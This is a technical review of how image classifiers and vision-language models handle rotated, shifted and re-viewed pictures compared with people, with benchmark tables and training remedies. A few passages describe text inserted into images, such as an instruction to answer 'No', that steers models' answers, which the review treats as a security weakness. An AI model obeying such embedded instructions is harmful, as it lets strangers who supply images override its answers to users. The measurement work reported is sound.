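A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that the two are always right and wrong on the same pictures. If a person is right 70% of the time and a network 67% of the time, the agreement expected by chance, c_exp, is 0.469 + 0.099, or about 57%. If they agree on 57% of the pictures, κ is 0. If they agree on 78%, it is about 0.5. Without this correction for chance, two very accurate viewers would look alike because both are nearly always right.

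In the original experiments, which used silhouettes, line drawings and pictures with swapped textures, networks agreed with one another even more than people did. Agreement between networks and people was close to chance for two of the three kinds of picture. One of the networks, CORnet-S, sends signals back through its layers as the brain does, but its errors resembled those of an ordinary ResNet-50. High agreement would not prove that two systems work alike, since different methods can produce the same answers, but agreement near chance is stronger evidence that they work differently.

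Ollikka and colleagues found the same pattern for rotated objects. The five networks' errors were significantly more consistent with one another than with those of people who had 40 milliseconds to look. Networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs looked like matches, while people mostly got it right. People had trouble with a jellyfish, which has roughly the shape and colour of a lampshade, but all the networks recognised it. Ollikka and colleagues infer that hurried people rely on overall structure and networks on detail. This is plausible, but it rests on selected pictures, and they acknowledge that a proper test would have to vary texture independently of structure.

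The size of the difference is also uncertain. Almost half of the rotated pictures were included because a network had misclassified them, which raises the agreement among networks. No single person saw all the pictures, so each human "viewer" in the analysis is a composite of three people. People who see a picture for only 40 milliseconds also have to guess at much of it, and random guesses match other people's answers only by chance.

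### More invariance or more work?

People's flat error rates have two possible explanations. Human perception may be more invariant than a network's, so that rotating an object changes the brain's representation of it less. Or people's first impressions may be fragile, and they may correct them by spending more time on hard views.

The results from brief exposures suggest that recognising objects under large rotations takes extra processing. At 40 milliseconds, people were 20 points worse on rotated objects than on upright ones. At 150 milliseconds, they were still almost ten points worse, although they no longer had any trouble with upright objects. If the first impression were invariant to rotation, a short glimpse would impair recognition of both equally. Even letters and digits show the effect. In an earlier experiment that Jolicoeur recounts, characters were rotated in steps of 30 degrees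 and shown briefly before a mask, and errors rose linearly with the angle.

How people use the time is less certain. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the brain may need it to gather enough evidence, since coarse and fine details reach the visual areas at different times. Signals may also pass back and forth between visual areas, which seems to begin after about 80 milliseconds and is disrupted by a mask. Eye movements and exchanges with other parts of the brain probably start too late, at 150 milliseconds or more, to explain why people improved so much between the two exposures. The image-only networks can't use extra time this way, because they perform the same fixed steps on every picture, easy or hard.

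A tilt of 30 degrees delays recognition by only about 20 milliseconds, so human vision is close to invariant to small tilts in practice, even if this takes a little extra processing. Networks therefore differ from people most clearly on slightly tilted photographs, which people recognise almost as well as upright ones. The difference is less clear for overturned objects, which people also find hard to recognise at a glance. Methods that turn a picture upright before recognising it imitate mental rotation, but whether people do this when they name an object is the least certain part of the evidence.

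## Are current vision-language models still sensitive?

Vision-language models from 2024 and 2025 still changed some of their answers when a picture shifted by a few pixels, mostly on a minority of pictures where their confidence was already low. It is unknown whether the strongest models of autumn 2026 (GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4) do the same, because none of the rotation and shift tests discussed here includes them.

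### Twenty-seven copies of each picture

Rosenfeld and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests in November 2025. Their main questions came from NaturalBench, which pairs every question with two images that have different answers, so a model can't do well by ignoring the image. They made 27 altered copies of each image and asked the same question about each one. They shifted eight copies sideways by 4 to 16 pixels, moving the pixels pushed off one side to the other. They added or cut off a margin of the same width on another eight. They shrank three to 90% of their original size, with or without a border, and rotated two by 30 degrees, one each way. On the last six, they put red text near the centre, such as an instruction to answer "No".

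The table gives the share of images on which at least one copy changed the answer. The first five models are open, meaning anyone can download and run them.

| Images with a changed answer (%) | Shift | Margin | Rotation | Inserted text | Any of the 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17 | 17 | 17 | 25 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 24 | 21 | 30 | 28 | 52 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 11 | 11 | 14 | 9 | 23 |
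| Phi-3.5-Vision | 14 | 13 | 27 | 13 | 36 |
| InternVL | 14 | 14 | 21 | 12 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 19 | 18 | 15 | 92 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17 | 17 | 16 | 41 | 49 |

For most of the open models, roughly a third of the images had at least one changed answer. That total includes changes caused by inserted text, which is not a harmless transformation. Without the text, the share for Qwen2.5-VL-7B must be between 17%, the figure for shifts alone, and 36%. Inserted text accounts for nearly all of GPT-4o's total, so that total can't be used to measure visual stability.

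The shift column is the cleanest. A single shift changed GPT-4o's answer 8% of the time. If every image were equally fragile, eight independent shifts would catch

1 − 0.92⁸ ≈ 49%

of the images, but they caught only 19%. On an affected image, then, three or four of the eight shifts changed the answer, while four images in five survived all of them. The two closed models answered questions about only 560 images, so the gap between GPT-4o's 19% and Gemini's 17% is well within chance. Some of the changes may not even come from the shift, since hosted models can answer an identical request differently from one time to the next.

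Visual changes mostly alter the model's answers on images that are already hard for it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 79% of all questions correctly, and 88% of those where its answer stayed the same under every visual change. Its accuracy on the rest was therefore around 60%, when guessing between two options would give 50%. On SeedBench, a broader set of questions, shifts changed an answer on 31% of the images with counting questions but 14% of those with questions about the scene as a whole. Whether the model counts four objects or five can depend on a detail that a shift moves across a patch boundary, but recognizing a kitchen rarely depends on such a detail.

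Uncertainty does not fully explain this sensitivity, though. In one example, shifting a picture by two pixels changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer about whether the picture contained two monarch butterflies. The probability of "yes" swung widely as the shift grew, whereas near-ties alone would produce small movements around 50%.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also used this instability to predict which of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers were correct. They trained a simple classifier on which changes destabilized small open models. It identified 40% of the correct answers at 92% precision, compared with 21% at the same precision using Gemini's own confidence. However, models overlapped only modestly in which images they were stable on, with correlations between pairs of models ranging from 0.11 to 0.35.

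### Words that the model obeys

Inserted text is a different problem. Wani and colleagues compared three overlays of the same size on images shown to Qwen3-VL-2B. Text that named an answer changed the model's choice 19.2% of the time, compared with 6.4% for random letters and 4.3% for an empty box. Covering part of the picture therefore explains little of the effect. The model sometimes follows the text it reads, which is a security weakness in systems that accept pictures from strangers but tells us little about how well the model tolerates ordinary viewing conditions.

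### When the answer ought to change

The rotation column needs a separate correction, because rotating a picture can change the correct answer to a question about position in the frame, such as which object is on the left. Even a 30-degree rotation moves an object directly above the centre sideways by half its distance from the centre (sin 30° = 0.5), which puts it clearly on the left or the right.

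Rosenfeld and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 separate the NaturalBench questions whose answers depend on the frame from those whose answers don't, then rotated the images through a full circle in 30-degree steps. Answers that depended on the frame changed much more often, but many of the others changed too. So the 15% and 16% for GPT-4o and Gemini overstate the errors by an unknown amount, which is another reason to prefer the figures for shifts.

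Rotation also made the objects smaller for some models. A square image rotated by 30 degrees needs a canvas 1.37 times as wide to stay fully in view. LLaVA-1.5 resizes every image to 336 by 336 pixels, so the object shrinks to 73% of its former width. The shrinkage affects small print most, and the tilt may too. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, rotation changed an answer on 26% of scanned documents and 23% of photographs containing text, compared with 14% of SeedBench images.

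### Same answer, different internal state

A model that keeps its answer may still process the altered picture differently. Wani and colleagues looked for this by recording the list of numbers that Qwen3-VL-2B computes just before it answers, and comparing the list for the original picture, a, with the list for the altered one, b:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A value of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. Inserted text lowered the similarity to 0.87 when the model answered freely. Shifts and margin changes left it at about 0.99.

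Wani and colleagues also measured the similarity between unrelated pictures, since a score of 0.99 means little without that baseline. In their smallest model, inserting text moved the internal state almost as far as swapping in a different picture, often without changing the answer. Ordinary geometric changes moved it much less. The paper's finding that the internal state can change substantially while the answer stays the same therefore rests largely on inserted text.

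Its other findings apply more directly to natural perturbations. A rotation changed the answer 12.2% of the time, about twice as often as a shift. Larger models were more accurate than smaller ones but no less sensitive. When the models were asked whether a picture contained a certain object, altering the picture could make them less likely to say yes, so they reported fewer objects that weren't there.

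Two papers from September 2026 extend the evidence to slightly newer open models and other kinds of images. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026), rotation changed 57.3% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers and 63.0% of Gemma-3-12B's on a medical test with about 200 questions. Exposure changes altered between 19% and 62% of answers, depending on the model and the questions. These rates are far higher than those on NaturalBench. General-purpose models are probably unsure about many medical images, and small changes do the most harm when a model is unsure.

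*Can't Find Waldo* (2026) attributes part of the variation to how a model preprocesses its input. On one benchmark, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision's answers varied considerably more under padding matched to its patches than under resizing, while several Qwen models reacted about equally to different transformations. Measured sensitivity to resizing may therefore reflect one model's preprocessing more than a general property of vision-language models.

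### Matching a picture with its rotated copy

In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by showing a model two pictures and asking whether rotating the first could give the second. The second picture was a rotated copy of the first in half the pairs and of something else in the other half, so guessing scores 50%. The pictures ranged from photographs to single characters, including 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 scripts, many of them rare.

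| Accuracy (%) | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 99.5 | 92.7 | 64.6 |
| Cartoons | 98.2 | 90.3 | 60.7 |
| Sketches of objects | 92.3 | 86.5 | 52.8 |
| Characters from 50 scripts | 75.6 | 76.9 | 56.6 |
| Printed Latin letters | 74.3 | 89.3 | 65.8 |
| Handwritten Latin letters | 67.8 | 68.3 | 56.0 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on recognising the content. A model that recognises a giraffe in both photographs can answer yes without comparing shapes, but it cannot do this with a character from an unfamiliar script. This explanation is consistent with the drop in performance from photographs to sketches to characters.

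The bottom half of the first column weakens this argument. Latin letters are very familiar, yet GPT-5.2 did no better on them than on characters from 50 scripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did gain from familiarity on printed letters, but not on handwritten ones. The photographs also had advantages besides familiarity. They were rotated only by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which keeps every pixel value intact, while the characters were rotated by 10 to 90 degrees. Models could also match the photographs by colour, but the characters were black strokes on white. Recognising the content probably helps a lot, but this experiment can't separate its effect from those of the other advantages.

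Many of the errors came from answering "no" too often. On printed Latin letters, GPT-5.2 accepted only 53% of the true copies, while wrongly accepting 5% of the other pairs. Qiu and colleagues then showed it two worked examples before each question, one matching and one non-matching. On Malayalam characters, its acceptance of true copies rose from 34% to 85%, while its correct rejections fell only from 94% to 91%. On Braille, acceptance rose from 8% to 73%, while correct rejections fell from 100% to 92%. Two examples were enough to bring out the ability, so GPT-5.2 did not lack it, which counts against the paper's view that the limitation is fundamental. Results for the other models were mixed. On Malayalam, Qwen3-VL-30B's acceptance rose from 2% to 72% while its correct rejections fell from 100% to 79%, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B still accepted none of the true copies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly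 worse.

Qwen3-VL-8B accepted just 0.5% of the true photographic copies as matches, yet it chose the right name for the object from a list of seven every time. This isn't a clean test of recognition under rotation, because the model saw the original picture next to the rotated one and could have identified the object from the original.

### Naming the orientation

Questions about orientation test equivariance, so a model can score low on them and still recognise objects perfectly. A fully invariant recogniser would score only 25%, which is chance level, when choosing among four orientations.

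Niu and colleagues asked models whether each image had been rotated 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees counterclockwise. These are the results on their set of 50 photographs, without special prompting.

| Correct (%) | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 41 | 81 | 59 |
| o3 | 100 | 45 | 70 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 50 | 72 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 65 | 85 | 21 |

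GPT-5's scores for the two sideways positions add up to 100%, the total a model would get if it always noticed that a picture was on its side but guessed the direction. The other three models come close, at 86% to 93%. The models apparently could not tell which way the pictures were turned. In a separate test with only the two sideways positions, GPT-4o answered "counterclockwise" for 248 of 300 pictures turned counterclockwise and for 259 of 300 turned clockwise. GPT-5 did better with only these two choices, so confusion about direction may not explain all of its errors in the full test.

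The models' ability to recognise upright pictures offers a way round the problem. Niu and colleagues turned each picture by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, asked for the orientation each time, and corrected the answers:

original angle = (model's answer − added turn) mod 360

If the picture started at 270 degrees, rotating it by another 90 makes it upright. The model then answers 0, and subtracting the added 90 gives −90, which is the same as 270. The final answer is the most common of the four corrected answers. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy at 270 degrees from 21% to 86%, and its accuracy was at least 80% in every position. The method needs four runs for each picture, and more if the picture could be at any angle.

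After further training on 1,000 rotated photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognised upside-down pictures about 80% of the time, up from 5%. But its scores at 90 and 270 degrees swung back and forth, one rising as the other fell.

Results are similar for objects turned in three dimensions. *Rotated, but How Far?* (October 2026) reports that nine open models were right 84.2% of the time about whether an object had turned. They averaged 39.2% when choosing among three ranges for the angle, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 88.9% for people. Closed models did better overall but showed the same gap between the two tasks.

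### Predicting a view that nobody has shown

*Readable Yet Unpredictable* sets the harder task of predicting what a picture would show after a half turn. Its most controlled part uses 342 short strings of characters that stay readable upside down. For example, "16" becomes "91" because the order reverses and the 6 turns into a 9.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B read 99.4% of the strings correctly, and 99.4% of the turned versions when it saw them. When it saw only the original, it predicted the turned version correctly 0.3% of the time. The best of the nine open models that *Readable Yet Unpredictable* tested reached 6.1%. Poor reading clearly didn't cause the failure, and poor vision may not have either, because models that received the strings as typed text also had great difficulty predicting the result. The task requires a procedure, reversing the string and replacing each character, which these small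 models carried out badly from both images and text.

In one model, Qwen3.5-VL-9B, the internal state during prediction came close to the state when reading the turned string, but the final answer still drifted back towards the original. The model seems to have had some of the needed information but not used it.

### What the vision encoder keeps

An earlier experiment found something comparable in the vision encoder, the part of a vision-language model that turns the picture into numbers. In *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) used block figures like those of Shepard and Metzler, as well as words and tabletop scenes with fruit. Each pair of pictures showed either two views of the same thing or one view and a mirror image. For every layer of an encoder, they averaged the descriptions of all the patches in each picture, then trained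 a small network to tell rotated pairs from mirrored ones using the two averages.

Equivariance helps on this task, because telling a turned object from its mirror image requires information about its pose. CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3 kept enough pose information for many of the tasks. They generally kept the most in their middle layers and often lost it by the last layer. When one block figure turned through a full circle, its descriptions in a layer that did well on the task traced a smooth loop. When the block figures could turn without restriction, only the largest DINOv3 model succeeded at all, and only around its eighteenth layer.

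An encoder trained on category labels alone did worse than these three. Mason and colleagues suggest that sorting pictures into categories rewards a network for ignoring pose. If so, training a network to recognise objects well may remove the information needed to name an orientation, and a language model that receives only the encoder's last layers would get little of it. The experiment doesn't establish that last step, because a classifier trained for the purpose can find information that a vision-language model has never learned to use.

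### The models of autumn 2026

Most of the evidence so far concerns models that companies have since replaced, sometimes more than once.

| Test | Newest models named | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Shifts, margins, size, small rotations |
| Niu and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Quarter turns, naming the angle |
| Qiu and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Rotated copies, matching |
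| *4MT-VLM*, 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna | Viewpoint on a scene |
| Kelly and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 | Names, wording, visual layout |

*4MT-VLM* (2026) is the most recent of the tests that change the view. Models had to identify a scene among similar alternatives, sometimes from a new viewpoint. Larger open models were better than smaller ones at identifying the scene from the same side, but not from another side. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 39% when the nearest wrong alternative typically differed by 6.8 metres, and 85% when it differed by 31.4 metres. GPT-5.6 Luna's score rose from 31% to 55% under the same conditions. Both models evidently keep the rough layout of the scene, but not enough detail to distinguish close alternatives.

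Only Kelly and colleagues tested the current leading models, and their test measures whether a model that can do a simple task does it every time. It does not measure invariance, because the four variants of a question change names, wording or visual details, and the right answer may differ among them. A model that gave the same answer to all four could therefore be wrong.

| All four variants right, four times each (%) | All questions | Vision questions |
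|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 85.8 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 80.5 | 69.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7 | 62.4 |

Random variation explains almost none of GPT-6.2 Astra's failures. It was right at least once in four tries on 97.9% of the questions, and right all four times on 97.5%, so when it failed a question, it usually failed all four times. Different models also tend to fail on the same variant. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. That variant produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three together produced 11. Small differences between pictures evidently still affect current models, though nobody has shown that rotations or shifts are among those differences.

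Perceptual errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting (23%). In Rosenfeld and colleagues' test of older models, questions about counting and location were also among the most sensitive to small shifts. If the new models are still sensitive to shifts, these questions are the place to look for it.

The scores don't show how the models compare with people. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and most of the pictures came from an image generator. People working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested them on the variants. If the variants were equally hard and a person's errors were independent, they would get all four right about 68% of the time (0.908⁴), even with one try at each. GPT-6.2 Astra may well be more consistent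 on these tasks than most people.

Longer reasoning improved vision scores only slightly. When Gemini 4 Carbon moved from low to high effort, its score for complete families rose from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematics and symbol handling, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision. People recognize objects in unusual orientations better when they have more time to look. Gemini 4 Carbon used its extra time to reason, which can catch an arithmetic mistake but may not recover a detail that the model misread in the picture.

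## Can training give a model human-like invariance?

Training a model on transformed pictures can greatly reduce the errors that the same transformations cause. The benefit depends on which transformed copies the training includes, and it can also make the model insensitive to changes that matter.

### Random copies and the worst of ten

Data augmentation gives the model a newly transformed copy of each photograph at every training step. It looks for weights w that minimise

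meanᵢ meanₜ loss(f_w(t(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is a photograph, yᵢ its label and t an allowed transformation. Adversarial training replaces the average over transformations with the maximum:

min over w of meanᵢ maxₜ loss(f_w(t(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

This is a min-max problem. The inner step finds the transformation of each photograph that most increases the model's loss, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

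Engstrom and colleagues could only approximate the inner step, because gradient search misses many damaging rotations and trying all 775 grid points would have multiplied the training time by several hundred. They used their worst-of-10 attack instead, training the network on whichever of each image's 10 transformed copies had the highest loss. This took about six times as long as ordinary training.

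| Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Untouched | One random transformation | Worst of all 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 76.0 | 63.4 | 31.4 |
| Random augmentation | 66.0 | 68.6 | 32.9 |
| Worst of ten | 76.1 | 73.2 | 52.8 |

Picking the worst of ten helps because most images cause errors under only a few transformations. If an image causes errors under 5% of them, random augmentation produces a failing copy in about 5% of passes through the data, compared with about 40% for the worst-of-ten method.

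Random augmentation raised worst-case accuracy by only 1.5 points, but it made the model's correct labels more stable. Of the photographs that each model labelled correctly when untouched, the model with standard training still labelled 41% correctly under every transformation, compared with 50% for the augmented model and 69% for the model with worst-of-ten training. Augmentation also lowered accuracy on untouched photographs by ten points, which cancelled most of the benefit.

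Training on tilted pictures need not cause that loss, since the worst-of-ten model was trained on copies drawn from the same range and lost nothing. The augmented model was also more accurate on randomly transformed photographs than on untouched ones. Its training may have fitted it so closely to tilted pictures with black corners that it became slightly less accurate on ordinary ones.

Augmentation worked much better on smaller images. On CIFAR-10, it raised worst-case accuracy from 2.8% to 58.9%, and worst-of-ten training raised it to 69.2%. On MNIST, augmentation raised it from 26.0% to 95.8%, and worst-of-ten training to 97.3%. Augmentation also helped on ImageNet when a black margin kept the whole photograph in view, raising worst-case accuracy from 15.4% to 28.5%. The finding that augmentation barely helps therefore applies only to ImageNet without that margin.

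### A vote over several copies

Engstrom and colleagues also tried a remedy that leaves the trained model unchanged. They made several copies of each input image, rotated each copy by up to 15 degrees and shifted it by up to 5% of the image size, then used the label the model gave most often.

Suppose a model classifies nine copies of an image and its errors on them are independent. If it is right on 80% of copies, a majority of the nine will be right 98% of the time. If it is right on only 40%, a majority will be right 27% of the time. Voting therefore corrects isolated failures but lowers accuracy where the model fails on most nearby copies.

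On ImageNet, voting raised the worst-of-ten model's worst-case accuracy from 52.8% to 56.5% but lowered its accuracy on untouched photographs by about one point. Voting helped the augmented model more, raising its worst-case accuracy from 32.9% to 44.5% and its accuracy on untouched photographs from 66.0% to 72.4%. The gain on untouched photographs fits the suggestion that this model handled slightly tilted pictures better than upright ones.

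Voting can also lower accuracy. On MNIST, it reduced the standard model's worst-case accuracy from 26.0% to 18.8%. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the standard model's accuracy on untouched images from 92.6% to 80.4%, probably because it replaced upright images with tilted ones that the model had never trained on.

### Searching for bad viewpoints

Training a model to handle viewpoint changes requires pictures of each object from many sides. In *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) obtained them from 3D models of 1,000 objects, ten in each of 100 ImageNet categories. They trained a neural radiance field for each object. This is a small network that learns the colour and density at every point in space from pictures taken from many sides, and can then render the object from new camera positions.

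The inner search adjusts six numbers, three for the camera's rotation and three for its position. A search for one worst view would be a poor guide for training, because the loss has several separate peaks and the classifier might learn to handle only the peak it was shown. Ruan and colleagues therefore searched for a spread of bad views, described by 15 bell-shaped clouds in the space of the six numbers:

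1. Draw 100 camera settings from the clouds.
2. Render a picture for each setting and compute the classifier's loss.
3. Move and reshape the clouds towards the settings with high loss.
4. Repeat, 50 times in the first round of training and ten times in later rounds.

Training as a whole solves

min over w of Σᵢ max over pᵢ of [average loss over views drawn from pᵢ + λH(pᵢ)]

where pᵢ is the set of clouds for object i and H is its entropy, a measure of how spread out the views are. The entropy term, weighted by λ, keeps the clouds from collapsing onto a single view.

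Two shortcuts made this computationally practical. After the first round, the program updated the clouds of only one object per category at a time. It also sometimes gave an object the clouds of another object in its category, because objects of the same kind, such as two sofas, tend to fool a classifier from similar angles. In an extended version, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), the search took three minutes per object on one graphics processor, compared with eight hours for an earlier method. Training a ResNet-50 on the 1,000 objects still took about 400 processor hours.

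### Do the gains reach unseen objects?

When Alcorn and colleagues trained a model on unusual poses, it helped little with other objects in the same categories. Ruan and colleagues trained on nine objects from each category, tested on the tenth, and got much better results on these unseen objects. The table compares training on rendered pictures from familiar angles, random angles and the angles the search found.

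| Accuracy (%) | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, searched views | Vision transformer, photographs | Vision transformer, searched views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.6 | 9.0 | 92.9 | 29.1 |
| Familiar angles added | 85.8 | 19.3 | 92.8 | 46.5 |
| Random angles added | 85.8 | 33.5 | 92.8 | 67.3 |
| Searched angles added | 85.7 | 59.6 | 92.6 | 83.1 |

Accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed, perhaps because training used 32 of them for every rendered view. The search helped, but random angles alone accounted for 38 of the 54 points the vision transformer gained.

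Alcorn and colleagues' training failed to carry over to unseen objects. Ruan and colleagues blame the older form of adversarial training, but training on random angles helped with unseen objects without any adversarial search. The larger number of objects, 900 rather than 30, may have mattered at least as much. Neither experiment tested categories for which the network had seen no unusual views.

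The gains were small on real photographs. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 64.7% to 66.0% on Common Objects in 3D, and from 35.9% to 37.4% on ObjectNet. On videos of everyday objects, it rose by 5.5 points when the object was a camera but by only 0.5 when it was a shoe. People rarely film objects from the worst angles, so there may have been fewer viewpoint errors to remove. The network may also have learned details of the rendered objects that real ones lack. We can't tell from these tests which explanation is right.

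The extended version also describes a way to certify a classifier, which works rather like voting. It averages the classifier's answers over random changes to the camera settings, drawn from a bell curve of width σ. If the leading label has a share p of the answers, that label stays in the lead for every change in the settings shorter than

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a distance along the bell curve. With a share of 90%, for instance, the guaranteed distance is 1.28σ. In practice p is an estimate from samples, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. It also depends on being able to render the object from new positions, so it can certify a model on known objects but cannot protect an answer about a single photograph.

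### Adapting vision-language models

Rendering new views at every training step would take a great deal of computation for a large vision-language model. In *Omniview-Tuning*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) instead used a stored collection of 4.6 million captioned pictures showing nearly 100,000 objects from many sides. A model wrote the captions, but it often misidentified objects seen from odd angles, so the researchers had to tell it each object's category in advance.

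Omniview-Tuning keeps CLIP's usual training objective, which matches pictures with captions, and adds a penalty for views whose descriptions differ too much. For each object it computes a typical description c, a weighted average over all views, and then picks the five views whose descriptions z lie farthest from c. The extra term is

λ × Σ max(d(z, c) + m, 0), over those five views

where d is a distance and m a fixed margin. The inner maximum is now just a choice among stored pictures. Pulling in only the outliers leaves most of the original descriptions nearly unchanged, and the method trains only a few per cent of the model's weights.

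The table gives results for the large versions of two CLIP models. ImageNet-V+ contains 100,000 pictures rendered from the bad viewpoints that Ruan and colleagues found in an earlier search. MIRO shows objects from all around, and OOD-CV shows them in unusual poses.

| Accuracy (%) | OpenCLIP, before | OpenCLIP, after | MetaCLIP, before | MetaCLIP, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.2 | 77.3 | 79.1 | 77.7 |
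| CIFAR-100 | 83.7 | 79.2 | 84.1 | 84.0 |
| Drawings and other artwork | 74.5 | 71.3 | 81.8 | 77.0 |
| ImageNet-V+ | 53.2 | 69.8 | 66.4 | 75.4 |
| MIRO | 42.3 | 50.0 | 48.1 | 46.4 |
| OOD-CV, unusual poses | 52.4 | 57.3 | 58.9 | 57.0 |

OpenCLIP improved on all three viewpoint tests. MetaCLIP, which started higher, gained nine points on ImageNet-V+ but lost nearly two on each of the others. ImageNet-V+ may overstate the gain, because the tuning data included the 1,000 objects from 2023 and the test pictures probably show the same ones. Ruan and colleagues describe the losses elsewhere as minor, which is fair for the large models on average but not for every test. A small OpenCLIP model's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 75.8% to 65.0%.

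The tuned encoder can also replace the original one inside a model that answers in words. The larger version of LLaVA named the right category for 26.4% of ImageNet-V+ pictures with the tuned encoder, up from 21.2% with the original. Its score on the unusual poses in OOD-CV barely changed. Two encoders trained to resist pixel-level attacks lowered the ImageNet-V+ figure to 8.4% and 12.1%, another sign that such training doesn't protect against viewpoint changes.

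### A visual diet modelled on infants

Newborns see a blurred, low-contrast world with little colour, and their vision sharpens over years. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) gave networks a similar sequence of pictures, which they call the developmental visual diet. The early pictures lack fine detail, which is meant to force the network to rely on overall shape. Unlike the methods above, this one does not show the network the changes it should learn to ignore.

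Every training picture passes through three filters whose settings depend on the network's simulated age, which runs from birth to 25 years. The first blurs the picture to imitate poor acuity. For a picture 224 pixels wide, an acuity of 20/600 corresponds to a blur of about nine pixels, and normal 20/20 vision to about 0.3 pixels.

The second filter imitates poor contrast sensitivity. It splits the picture into wave patterns of different widths and deletes those whose strength lies below a threshold, which falls as the network ages. A strong pattern, such as the broad difference between a dark animal and a bright sky, survives even at birth, while faint texture disappears. The third filter mixes the picture with a grey copy:

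picture at age t = (1 − Sₜ) × grey + Sₜ × colour

where Sₜ, the sensitivity to colour, rises from 0 to 1.

The main test used pictures with conflicting cues, such as the outline of an airplane filled with elephant skin. Shape bias is

(answers that match the shape) / (answers that match the shape or the texture)

Adults score about 0.96. A ResNet-50 trained in the usual way on 1.5 million pictures scored 0.34. Models trained on three versions of the diet, with increasingly strong early limits on vision, scored 0.70, 0.83 and 0.90. The mildest version also raised ordinary accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0%, but the middle one lowered it by 4.3 points.

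The formula excludes answers that match neither cue, so a high score doesn't mean the network recognised most of the shapes. In a separate test with simple shapes hidden in natural scenes, the strongest diet raised the share of shapes recognised from 8.7% to 36.2%. The network had evidently become better at using shape, but it still missed nearly two thirds of the shapes.

The contrast filter alone raised the network's shape bias from 0.34 to 0.73. All three filters together raised it to 0.85, so contrast alone provided about three quarters of the gain. Lu and colleagues state that contrast alone was enough to match the full diet, which is slightly stronger than their figures support. Blur alone, which earlier researchers had emphasised, reached only 0.41. Each figure comes from a single training run. Shuffling the simulated ages produced a weaker shape bias than presenting them in sequence.

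Networks trained on the middle diet were also about twice as accurate as ordinary networks on images with severe noise, blur or weather effects. Under one pixel-level attack, accuracy rose from 11% to 39%, but the attacker could change each value by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The commonly used limit, 8/255, is about 31 times as large.

Lu and colleagues did not test rotation, shifts or viewpoint. They trained both the diet-trained networks and the ordinary ones on randomly rotated pictures and pictures with altered perspective, so any tolerance of rotation could have come from those pictures. Relying more on shape would not necessarily help. Turning a bus onto its roof changes its outline more than the texture of its paint, so a network that depends on outlines might be more sensitive to the turn. Running the trained networks on Engstrom and colleagues' grid would be an easy way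 to test this.

### Harm to particular categories

Training that raises average accuracy can still lower it for some categories. Balestriero and colleagues reported in 2022 that strong augmentation lowered accuracy on some ImageNet categories by as much as 20%. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) reports that Balestriero's team found such effects for both cropping and random colour changes.

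Part of that harm came from the labels. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, repeated the experiment with random cropping on a ResNet-50, but also scored the answers against revised labels, which allow several correct names for one picture. For the 50 worst-affected categories, the average loss shrank from about 5 points to 1. The number of categories that lost more than 4 points from the strongest cropping fell from 83 to 37, and with the revised labels none lost more than 11.

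The remaining harm arises because a cropped picture keeps its original label. A tight crop of a car may show little except a wheel, so the network learns to call such pictures cars, and then mislabels pictures whose correct label is "wheel". Balestriero and colleagues had tried to protect the affected categories by not augmenting them, but this failed because the misleading pictures come from the car category, so the cropping of cars has to change. Kirichenko and colleagues adjusted the augmentation of the interfering categories and gained 2.5 points on the affected group.

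These experiments did not involve rotation, but rotation can mislead a network in the same way if it makes members of one category look like members of another.

### The 6 and the 9

Suppose a training set contains equal numbers of 6s and 9s, all the 6s look alike, and a 6 turned by 180 degrees looks exactly like a 9. If we measure every digit's angle as if it were a 6, an upright 6 is at 0 degrees and an upright 9 is at 180. If training turns each digit by a random angle of up to L degrees either way, the 6s cover angles from −L to L and the 9s cover angles from 180 − L to 180 + L.
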